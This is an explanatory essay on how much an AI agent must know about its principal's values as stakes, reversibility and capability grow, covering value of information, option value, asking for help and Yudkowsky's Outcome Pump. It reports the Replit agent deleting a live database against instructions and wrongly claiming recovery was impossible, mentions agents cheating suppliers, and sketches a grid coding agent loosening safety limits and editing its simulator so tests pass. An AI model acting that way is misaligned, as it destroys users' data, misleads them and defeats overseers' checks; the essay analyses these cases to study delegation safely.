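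Higher stakes can make it worth asking several unreliable colleagues. Suppose there are three, each right six times in ten and wrong independently of the others. If all three say B, the agent's confidence in A falls to 41 per cent and it should switch. That happens about 11 per cent of the time, so asking all three is worth 0.2 at the original stakes and 20 at a hundred times the stakes. Each question subtracts 5 from the payoff, or 15 in total, so the three are worth asking only at the higher stakes. A program that looked only one question ahead would never ask the first, because one answer alone could not change its choice. Boutilier instead plans the whole sequence, which takes far more computation and so has to be approximate.

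Recent versions use language models to estimate the probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models play two guessing games by asking yes-or-no questions. A correct guess was worth 1 for an animal and 10 for a patient's illness. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash halved its questions about animals, from an average of 8.5 to 4.2. Its questions about illnesses fell only from 7.6 to 7.0. GPT-4.1 hardly changed in either game, so the evidence of sensitivity to stakes comes from one model, and both models are now old.

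One pair of games compares an agent that weighs the value of each question with one told to keep asking until it is 90 per cent confident. In the animal game, the first agent stopped after eight questions, only 55 per cent confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The second asked seventeen questions and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the second agent stopped after nine questions, 90 per cent confident of a wrong diagnosis, while the first asked thirteen and got it right. Dong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such results occur. In both games, the agents lacked a fact, the name of an animal or a disease, rather than knowledge of the principal's values.

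In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on household tasks where the missing information was a simulated user's preferences. Their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were poor at judging when to ask, and asked fewer clarifying questions the more they reasoned.

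A benchmark described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same standard to an agent's questions. It values each hidden fact by the loss that not knowing it could cause, and it includes controls for facts that would not change the plan. An agent that asks about everything therefore gets no credit for thoroughness.

### One more bit for each doubling

So far we have assumed that the agent either knows a trade-off or doesn't. Usually it has a rough estimate, and relying on that estimate can do more harm when the stakes are higher.

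Suppose a trade-off weight lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and an error in it can cost the principal up to that fraction of the stakes. The stakes are €128 and the principal will tolerate a loss of €16, so the agent has to place the weight within a band one-eighth wide. That takes three bits, as it did for the price of quiet, or three yes-or-no answers that each halve the range. If the stakes double to €256, the band has to be one-sixteenth wide and the agent needs a fourth answer. In general, with stakes $S$ and a tolerable loss $L$, it needs about

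$$\log_2\frac{S}{L}$$

answers. Doubling the stakes adds one bit, and multiplying them by a thousand adds only about ten.

This is ordinary binary search, and it extends to several weights. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, consider an agent that can't choose which situations arise. In each one it must estimate a weighted sum, such as the right dose of a drug for a patient with particular features, and then learns only whether its estimate was too high or too low. With $d$ weights, their method makes at most about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ estimates that are off by more than $\varepsilon$. No method can do much better than $d$ separate binary searches. An agent with ten weights to learn therefore needs roughly ten more bits each time the stakes double, one for each weight.

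Guaranteeing a limit on the worst-case loss takes one more bit of value knowledge for each doubling of the stakes. If the principal cares only about the average loss, about half a bit is enough. Halving the error halves both the chance of a wrong choice and the typical loss from one, so the average loss falls to a quarter.

Unreliable answers make precision much more expensive. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study an agent that learns weights by asking which of two options a person prefers. When the answers are always right and the agent can choose the options, it can find $m$ weights to within $\varepsilon$ using a number of questions proportional to $m\log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$, which again means about one more per weight for each doubling. When people sometimes answer wrongly, the agent repeats each question and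 takes the majority answer. If they are right with probability $p$ on the finest comparison that matters, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

People answer least reliably when they value two options almost equally, and estimating their values more precisely requires asking them to compare such options. If halving the error reduces $p$ from 60 to 55 per cent, each question needs about four times as many repetitions. The agent still needs only one more bit about each weight, but each answer now provides a small fraction of a bit.

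There may also be a limit to how precise people's answers can be. Chajewska and colleagues note that the same person gives very different figures for the same preference depending on how the question is asked, and that the order in which an interviewer tries the numbers also affects the result. An agent that needs a weight to within 1 per cent can't get it from someone whose answers vary by 10 per cent with the method of asking. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the method would affect those answers too.

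Higher stakes increase the number of demonstrations an agent needs far more than the number of questions it must ask. In the bound Foster and colleagues proved, the number of demonstrations grows in direct proportion to the range of payoffs, so the agent that needed 138 needs 276 when the stakes double and 138,000 when they are a thousand times as high. For that thousandfold increase, an agent that asks well-chosen questions and gets reliable answers needs about ten more questions per weight.

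The difference comes from who picks the examples. A demonstration shows whatever choice came up, and in most choices the options aren't close enough in value to reveal a weight precisely. Ge and colleagues give an extreme case in which one of the two options is always better in every respect. If the consultant's past hotels were always both cheaper and quieter than the alternatives, a thousand bookings would reveal nothing about how many euros quiet is worth. This imprecision hardly matters when stakes are low, but it makes even a long record of past choices a weak basis for a much bigger decision.

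### Do high stakes raise the standard for knowing?

An agent may have a precise figure and still have little reason to trust it. In the example with a perfectly reliable question, the confidence it needs before acting without asking is easy to calculate. If the right choice is worth $S$, the wrong one nothing, and the question costs $c$, the agent should go ahead only when its confidence is above

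$$1 - \frac{c}{S}.$$

If asking a question carries a penalty of 5, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 50 per cent when $S$ is 10, 95 per cent when $S$ is 100, and 99.5 per cent when $S$ is 1,000. An agent that is 70 per cent sure may act in the first case but not in the other two.

Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge itself requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. In the standard example, Bob wants to deposit money at a bank on a Friday, but he sees long queues and decides to come back on Saturday. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on whether he is right, while in the other, the couple will be in serious trouble if the money isn't in their account by Monday.

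Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued in 2002 that people are justified in believing something only if it is reasonable for them to act as though it were true. In the second version it would be reckless for Bob to drive home, so by this test his evidence doesn't justify his belief. Jason Stanley defended a similar view of knowledge in 2005, arguing that the same evidence can give knowledge to someone with little to lose but not to someone with a lot to lose. A rival view, contextualism, holds that the standard for "know" is higher when the people using the word have more at stake.

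Critics of both, known as classic invariantists, hold that the standard for knowledge stays the same whatever the stakes. When stakes are high, people may become less sure of what they believed or look harder at the evidence, and either could explain why they hesitate to say they know. On this view, Bob can know that the bank will be open and still be foolish not to check.

Much of the argument relied on assumptions about what ordinary speakers would say about Bob, but surveys mostly suggest that the stakes don't affect their answers. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version of the case to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Among the 3,530 who correctly understood how important the deposit was, 85 per cent agreed that Bob knew in the low-stakes version, compared with 82 per cent in the high-stakes version.

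Other ways of asking give different results. The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou had people imagine saying "I know the bank will be open" and then learning that a lot depended on it. When asked if they stood by the claim, 48 per cent withdrew it, compared with 9.8 per cent of those who learned nothing new and 96 per cent of those who received evidence against the claim. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, replicated the effect and also found it for claims about what someone else knew. Porter and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, tested two kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. Stakes made no difference when people judged whether given evidence was enough for knowledge, but did make a difference when people said how much evidence someone would need.

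These results don't settle what knowledge is, because people may withdraw a claim they still think was true if they no longer want anyone to rely on it. The dispute matters less for delegation, since both sides can agree that Bob should check. They disagree only about whether to say he lacks knowledge.

The dispute over what "know" means does matter for how a principal words an instruction. "Only go ahead if you know what I'd want" becomes stricter as the stakes rise on Stanley's view, but not on the classic invariantists'. Since the agent may understand it either way, the principal would do better to say what harm a mistake would cause.

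### Attitude to risk

In the opening argument, higher stakes multiplied the value of every result by the same number. In practice, they usually multiply the amount of money, and ten times the money is rarely ten times as valuable to the person who receives it.

For someone with €100,000 who values every doubling of wealth equally, an even chance of winning or losing €100 is as bad as a certain loss of about five cents. An even chance of winning or losing €50,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about €13,400. The bet is 500 times as large, but the equivalent loss is about 268,000 times as large. An agent can therefore ignore this person's attitude to risk when making small purchases for them, but not when investing their savings.

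An agent that infers its principal's attitude to large risks from the small bets they refuse can badly misjudge it, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose a person would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they refuse only because extra money is worth less to them the more they have, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

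This happens because refusals of small bets compound. Refusing the first bet means the $110 gained is worth no more to the person than the $100 lost. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is therefore worth at most ten-elevenths as much to them as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210. By the time they are $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth only about 1 per cent of what it is worth to them now, and even a billion more dollars would add little.

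Hardly anyone is like that, so people who refuse small bets must usually have some other reason. Rabin suggested that they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. An agent that had watched its principal refuse a hundred small bets, and assumed the standard explanation, would turn down almost every sensible investment on their behalf. Small choices depend very little on the attitude to risk that matters for large ones, and can give a false impression of it.

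At higher stakes, the agent has to know something it could previously leave out. For money, this might be a single extra number describing how quickly additional wealth loses its value. The agent has to ask about large sums directly, because few people have made enough choices of that size for anyone to infer the number from experience. But hypothetical questions about losing half of one's savings are hard to answer well.

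The opening argument holds if stakes are measured strictly in value to the principal, since that value already includes the principal's attitude to risk. But defining stakes this way doesn't help the agent, which still has to find out how much the large sums are worth to this principal.

### Choices the principal has never had to make

Large stakes may also force a choice between things the principal has never compared, most clearly in end-of-life decisions. A job offer in another country can also make someone decide within a week how much of their career they would give up to live near an ageing parent, even if decades of ordinary decisions never required it.

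Some of the apparent effect of stakes comes from breadth, since even a small choice like whether to take a work call during a parent's birthday lunch sets work against family. Stakes can also be enormous without adding any values to compare. An agent choosing between two otherwise identical government bonds for a pension fund may have billions at stake, but it only has to pick the one that pays more.

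Stakes still have an effect of their own. In small matters, people can leave a conflict between two values unresolved, because deciding by coin toss would do little harm. They take the call one year and ignore it the next, and never work out how much of one value they would give up for the other. At high stakes a coin toss is no longer acceptable, so they have to compare the two values. Higher stakes had the same effect in the five trade-offs, where they made it worth asking about things the agent had been able to ignore.

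Calculating the value of information assumes that the principal has an answer to give, but they may not have one. Someone who has never weighed their career against a parent's needs may have no settled preference, and any figure they give for the trade-off may depend heavily on how the agent asks. Time to think and people to talk to would probably help them more than better questions, and sometimes the agent does best to postpone the choice.

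A task can have very high stakes and still require little knowledge of people's values. When a pilot lands an airliner, two hundred lives may depend on the landing, but the pilot needs to know almost nothing about what each passenger cares about. They all want to land safely, and none would trade that for an earlier arrival. The pilot does need to know a lot about the wind, speed, height and state of the runway, and to be very sure of it, but those are facts, not values. Automatic systems have landed airliners since the 1960s without any information about the passengers' values beyond what their designers took for granted.

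In terms of the earlier example, the pilot is already certain that everyone prefers A. Another question about their preferences would be worth nothing, whether the plane carries one passenger or two hundred. The pilot also needs little precision, because a safe landing is so much better than a crash that any sane set of weights would favour it.

If both engines failed over a city, and the pilot had to choose between a river the aircraft might not reach and a road with cars on it, the pilot would have to weigh the passengers' chances of survival against those of people on the ground. The same lives on board would be at stake as before, but there would no longer be an option that everybody wants.

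## Can undoing an action, or asking first, stand in for knowing?

An agent that doesn't know enough about its principal's values can ask before it acts. It can also act first and put things right if the principal objects, as the consultant's agent does when it books a room with free cancellation. Either way, it seems to need to know less about those values than an agent that must get everything right alone. The better choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action.

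### What an irreversible action gives up

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. Development can't be undone, but people who wait a year can still develop the land then. If they may learn more about its worth in the meantime, developing it now means losing the chance to use what they learn, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

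An agent that tidies up its principal's files can face the same choice. Suppose that deleting an old archive would save storage worth 4 to the principal, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the principal would count its deletion as a loss of 10. The agent could ask first, but by the time the answer arrived, deleting the archive would save only 3.

| What the agent does | Principal doesn't mind the loss (70%) | Principal minds (30%) | Expected value |
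|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes now | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| Keeps the archive for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then deletes if the principal agrees | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then deletes | 3 | −7 | 0 |

An agent that compared only the first two rows would delete the archive, since 1 is more than 0. But asking first is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the agent gains 1.1 by waiting for an answer. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting would let people learn more.

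The last row of the table shows why learning matters, since an agent that waits without finding anything out does worse than one that deletes at once. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) makes this point and shows that the gain from learning is a value of information, like Howard's, for someone who has kept their options open. Here the agent can expect 2.1 if it learns the answer before choosing and 0 if it doesn't, so the gain is 2.1. The gain can never be negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a principal who is happy to gamble should want the agent to ask.

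So far the agent has had to delete the whole archive or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions need to change when development can be partial, and other economists suggested that the prospect of learning often fails to favour caution in such cases. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this prospect favours caution much more widely, and that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. One exception, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, arises when a person is very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another.

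The uncertainty in these models is often about facts, such as which species live in the valley. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning to uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason to conserve things. This matters for delegation because a principal may not yet know what they will want. Someone whose parent has just died, for example, may not know if they will ever want to read the parent's old emails. They would be guessing if the agent asked today, but if it kept the emails for a year, they might be able to give a real answer.

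There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting usually is. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost of committing now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75 per cent of what people were willing to pay. But in a study of forests in Costa Rica, the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, which suggests that working out what people value can matter more than keeping the choice open.

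### Undoing a mistake postpones the question

Now suppose the agent backs up the archive before deleting it. If the principal objects, the agent restores the files, and the trouble leaves the principal 1 worse off than if the agent had left them alone. Deleting now is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, compared with 2.1 for asking first.

The backup doesn't give the agent any knowledge of the principal's values. The agent learns whether this principal wanted the archive either by asking beforehand or by seeing whether the principal objects afterwards. It gets about 0.88 bits of information either way, as long as silence after the deletion means that the principal doesn't mind. So reversibility changes when the agent needs the knowledge but, in this example, not how much it ends up with.

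Deleting first can save the principal a lot of effort, though. For a hundred archives like this one, the principal would make about thirty complaints instead of answering a hundred questions.

With a backup, the agent also needs less confidence to delete without asking. It should be more than 50 per cent sure that the principal won't mind, rather than more than about 86 per cent.

An agent that asks first or keeps a backup also doesn't need to know precisely how bad losing the archive would be. The loss could count as 10 or 10,000 without changing any of the results, because the principal never suffers it. The size of the loss matters only if the agent is thinking of deleting the archive with no backup and no permission. At a 30 per cent chance that the principal would object, it should do so only if the loss would count as less than about 6.3.

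Reversible actions are especially useful when the principal adds instructions halfway through a job. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, tested this on simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. When a new instruction arrived, their method had the agent find the earliest conflicting action that it couldn't simply reverse, return to the point just before it, compensate for what it had done since, and carry on. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps. But if the agent had already done something that conflicted with the new instruction and that nobody could remedy, no method could fully satisfy the principal.

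Trying something reversible may even be a better way to learn about a principal's values than asking. People can often see that a draft is wrong even if they couldn't have said beforehand what they wanted, and a draft is easy to throw away.

### Asking when mistakes are permanent

Some mistakes have no backup, and one of them is enough to ruin everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that faces such mistakes but can ask a mentor for help. For a delegated task, the mentor could be the principal or someone who knows what the principal would want. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks, and the mentor answers by showing what they would do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance that step $t$ passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting safely through $T$ steps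 is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

The agent's excess risk is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's own.

The first result is that if the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero as the task gets longer, its excess risk of catastrophe approaches 100 per cent in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. To avoid this, the agent must keep asking at a steady rate.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other kind. Each wrong action has a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the safe action for at most a tenth of the kinds. It has to guess for the rest and gets about half of them wrong, taking about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe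 is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

Ten thousand well-placed questions, at only 1 per cent of the steps, would have been enough here. In the theorem's worst cases, however, the number of kinds grows with the length of the task. For any agent that gradually stops asking, at least one such case has too many kinds for its questions to cover.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern it can learn. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a class of limited complexity, and for some classes the situations must also not be too concentrated. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which the rate of asking and the excess risk both go to zero as the task gets longer. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and sometimes asks at random to improve that guess. It also asks whenever the situation is unlike every earlier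 one where it asked and the mentor took the action the agent is now considering. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

This relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation:

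$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, $x$ and $x'$ are two situations, and $L$ is a fixed number. (The recoverability term in Foster and colleagues' work on imitation measured what a wrong action costs if an expert takes over straight afterwards, but after a catastrophe there is nothing left to take over.)

The agent never finds out how risky its actions were or why the mentor chose differently. The guarantee covers every pattern of risks that satisfies the assumption, so the agent doesn't need to know how bad any outcome would be. But it has to learn what the mentor would do, and the guarantee allows for more questions when the mentor's policy is more complicated. Asking for help therefore lets the agent start with very little knowledge of values, but it still has to acquire that knowledge along the way.

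In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, so it could succeed by being safe and useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add ordinary rewards and let an early action permanently limit what the agent can do later. For example, one of two untried actions might lead to high rewards and the other to low rewards for ever, so an agent that tries one to find out which is which may be stuck with low rewards. They prove that with a mentor's help, and under much the same assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero.

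These guarantees take effect very slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound on the rate of asking in the 2025 version is about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the bound is about 3 per cent with one feature and 53 per cent with ten. Getting it down to 1 per cent with ten features would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that a set of examples at the start could help considerably, because the agent wouldn't have to learn everything by asking. This is a reason to give the agent some knowledge of its principal's values in advance.

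The agent must also be able to judge perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem. It has to see the whole situation and know which policies the mentor might be following. The mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and their policy can't change. A principal who is asleep, has changed their mind, or has never thought about the question doesn't meet these conditions. An agent that does nearly as well as its mentor is safe only if the mentor is safe.

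### What it takes to undo something

Agents act through tools, such as commands that edit a file or send a message, and researchers have begun to classify these tools by how far their effects can be undone. Zhai and colleagues use four classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five and gives draft labels to 536 tools.

| Class | What it means | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
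| Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in the last class. But labelling a tool takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it.

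Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email that an outsider has read fails the third requirement, even if there is a backup.

Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Suppose the principal notices only half of the wrong deletions before the backup expires. Deleting the archive first is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6) = 1.75, so asking first is better again. Deleting first is better only if the principal notices more than about 73 per cent of wrong deletions in time. That is a lot to expect with an archive, which people may not open for years.

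Asking has a similar weakness, because waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent. An agent that waits for permission to delete an archive may find that the disk filled up overnight and the day's new records were never saved. The agent therefore needs to know beforehand which loss the principal would mind more.

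Undoing an action can also destroy what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the original file erased the other person's work every time. A method that merged the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one if they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, the agent undid its creation of a database table after someone had added a row to it. This returned the database to exactly its original state but deleted the new row.

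Even when nobody else is involved, whether something counts as restored depends on what the principal valued in it. Suppose an agent restores a folder of photographs, but every file now has today's date. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to look at the pictures, but it does to someone who needs the dates for an insurance claim. To count an action as "compensable", Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's revised instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi require the principal to accept the remaining difference. An agent therefore can't call an action compensable without some idea of what its principal would accept.

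### Would anyone mind, or would this principal mind?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

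The agent needed to know almost nothing about Lemkin in particular to avoid this mistake. Almost anyone would mind losing a live database, and Lemkin's instructions covered the case anyway. Knowing more about Lemkin's values also wouldn't have corrected the agent's false belief that the data couldn't be restored. If Lemkin had trusted that belief, a reversible loss could have become permanent.

An agent can often work out when to ask from general knowledge. The 30 per cent in the archive example could be the share of people who would mind losing an archive like that. With the same payoffs and no backup, an agent should delete without asking if fewer than one person in seven would mind. It can therefore clear out temporary files that a program will recreate. If 99 per cent would mind, as with a live database, asking is worth only 0.03 before counting the principal's time, so the agent should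 leave the data alone. Old archives fall in between, so the agent needs an answer from this particular principal.

This gets harder as the possible loss grows. If losing the archive could count as 1,000 instead of 10, the agent should delete without asking only if fewer than about one person in a thousand would mind. General knowledge is rarely that exact. But people probably agree more about very serious losses than about old files, so the agent may seldom be in doubt about them.

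Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a safeguard that relies entirely on general knowledge. A human curator records how to undo each of an agent's actions and scores how reversible the action is from 0 to 1, deducting for losses such as a cancellation fee. The safeguard blocks any plan whose least reversible step scores below 0.8. For example, an otherwise reversible booking goes ahead if the curator deducts 0.1 for the fee, but not if the curator deducts 0.3. The right deduction depends on how much the customer minds the fee, but the curator has to choose it before any customer appears.

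On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, the safeguard improved the average results of four of the six models. On retail tasks, where success depends mostly on what the user wants, it made five of the six worse. The scores measure task completion, not harm avoided, so the safeguard may have prevented harm they don't show. Still, blocking actions that are hard to undo seems to work less well when the right action depends on the particular customer.

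Asking about everything that might be hard to undo is also a burden. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule of this kind to records of 1,209 ordinary tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have stopped the agent for approval an average of about 1.6 times per task. Only 119 of the 770 tasks the agent had completed successfully would have gone through without a request. An agent that knew its principal better would already know some of the answers and could skip those requests.

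A general rule against irreversible deletion also assumes that keeping things does no harm. A patient who asks an agent to erase their medical records from a laptop they are about to sell wants a deletion that nobody can undo. If the agent leaves a backup on the laptop just in case, the buyer may be able to read the records.

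## Does a more capable agent need to know more for the same task?

So far, the task has changed while the agent's abilities stayed the same. Suppose instead that the consultant asks three agents with different abilities for a quiet room in Lyon on Tuesday. The first can only choose from a list of hotels. The second can also phone the hotels and negotiate. The third can do anything a clever person with plenty of money and an internet connection could do, so it might send the council false complaints until the nightclub across the street closes.

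The request is equally short and narrow in all three cases, but the third agent has to know that the consultant would object to things the first agent could never do. Perhaps what an agent must know depends on the range of things it can do, rather than on the task's length, breadth, stakes or reversibility.

### A short wish and a powerful device

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner uses a photograph to identify her and sets it to get her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky.

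The owner could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. The device also has a button for owners who regret their wish, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. This doesn't help, because a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach it.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The device's owner wants their mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified. They would reluctantly give up the family dog to save her, and may be unsure about sacrificing a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. The owner can't predict which of these trade-offs will matter, because that depends on how the device gets her out. The rescue is already difficult, and Yudkowsky adds that a longer-term or wider-ranging wish would be worse.

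The rescue has very high stakes, and nobody can undo a death, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of capability. But a firefighter would face the same stakes and need hardly any instructions, partly because firefighters already share most of the owner's values and partly because they can't do most of the terrible things that the device can. A robot with no values would also need hardly any instructions if it could only carry people downstairs, because it couldn't blow up the gas main. Yudkowsky allows for this, since one of his three kinds of genie is not very powerful or intelligent.

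A wider range of plans is dangerous if an agent always picks the one that best fits the wording of a request. Suppose one plan in a thousand is horrible but fits the wording better than any decent plan does. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan and therefore choosing it. With a thousand plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is over 99.99 per cent.

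In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that people have misread the essay as claiming that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values. He meant that what such an AI would have to *want* is complex. Today's language models can easily explain why nobody should blow up a building to get someone out of it. But that knowledge protects the mother only if the agent acts on it. Some of the vending-machine agents apparently cheated their suppliers while knowing that people would object.

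### How many bits a safe goal needs

Yudkowsky doesn't say how large a morality is, but Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound, in bits, on how much a very capable agent must know about its principal's values. They assume the agent knows its environment perfectly and always picks the course of action that scores best on its proxy $\hat r$, rather than on the principal's true preferences $r^*$.

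The bound depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome $o$ is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment $\rho^*$ can bring it about:

$$\alpha^*(o) = \sup_{\pi}\,\rho^*(o\mid\pi),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over everything the agent could do. The principal doesn't know exactly what the environment will be like, so the bound uses the average of this figure over possible environments. Let $p$ be that average for the most attainable outcome.

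The other ingredient is a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, below which a result counts as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues place it between two reference points. One is the value of an agent that knows nothing about either the world or its principal, such as a robot with a random, untrained network for a brain. It would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of an agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what anyone wants. It would rearrange the world very competently, and people would probably hate the result. Call this second value, plus a margin of half its standard deviation, the baseline $b$. If the agent is to do at least as well as the threshold, then

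$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right].$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits, and dividing it by the attainability gives the total.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
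| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only one in a hundred is safe. The agent goes through outcomes in order of their proxy score, best first, and brings about the first one it can. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, the agent will go through about a thousand before it finds one. The principal can't tell in advance where the agent will stop, so the proxy has to put good outcomes all the way down the list, not only at the top. Raising the chance that an entry is safe from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 2.3 bits, and the list needs about a thousand such entries.

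In the first row of the table, an agent that could bring about any outcome would need only 2.3 bits, because a single safe outcome would be enough. This looks odd if the bound is supposed to show that more capable agents need to know more. Capability still raises the requirement, because the bound applies to an agent that finds the best plan by its proxy, whereas the helpless robot on the floor is above the threshold without knowing anything about its principal. The theorem therefore shows a big difference between a perfect planner and a helpless one, but not that the requirement rises steadily between the two.

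### A coding agent on the power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. Suppose instead that it is extremely capable, and that its proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but eventually there may be a catastrophic one.

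Anyone who noticed this trick could change the proxy to rule it out, but it is difficult to list all the other tricks beforehand. An outcome here is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative guesses, but they show how the amount of data per outcome multiplies with the number of outcomes.

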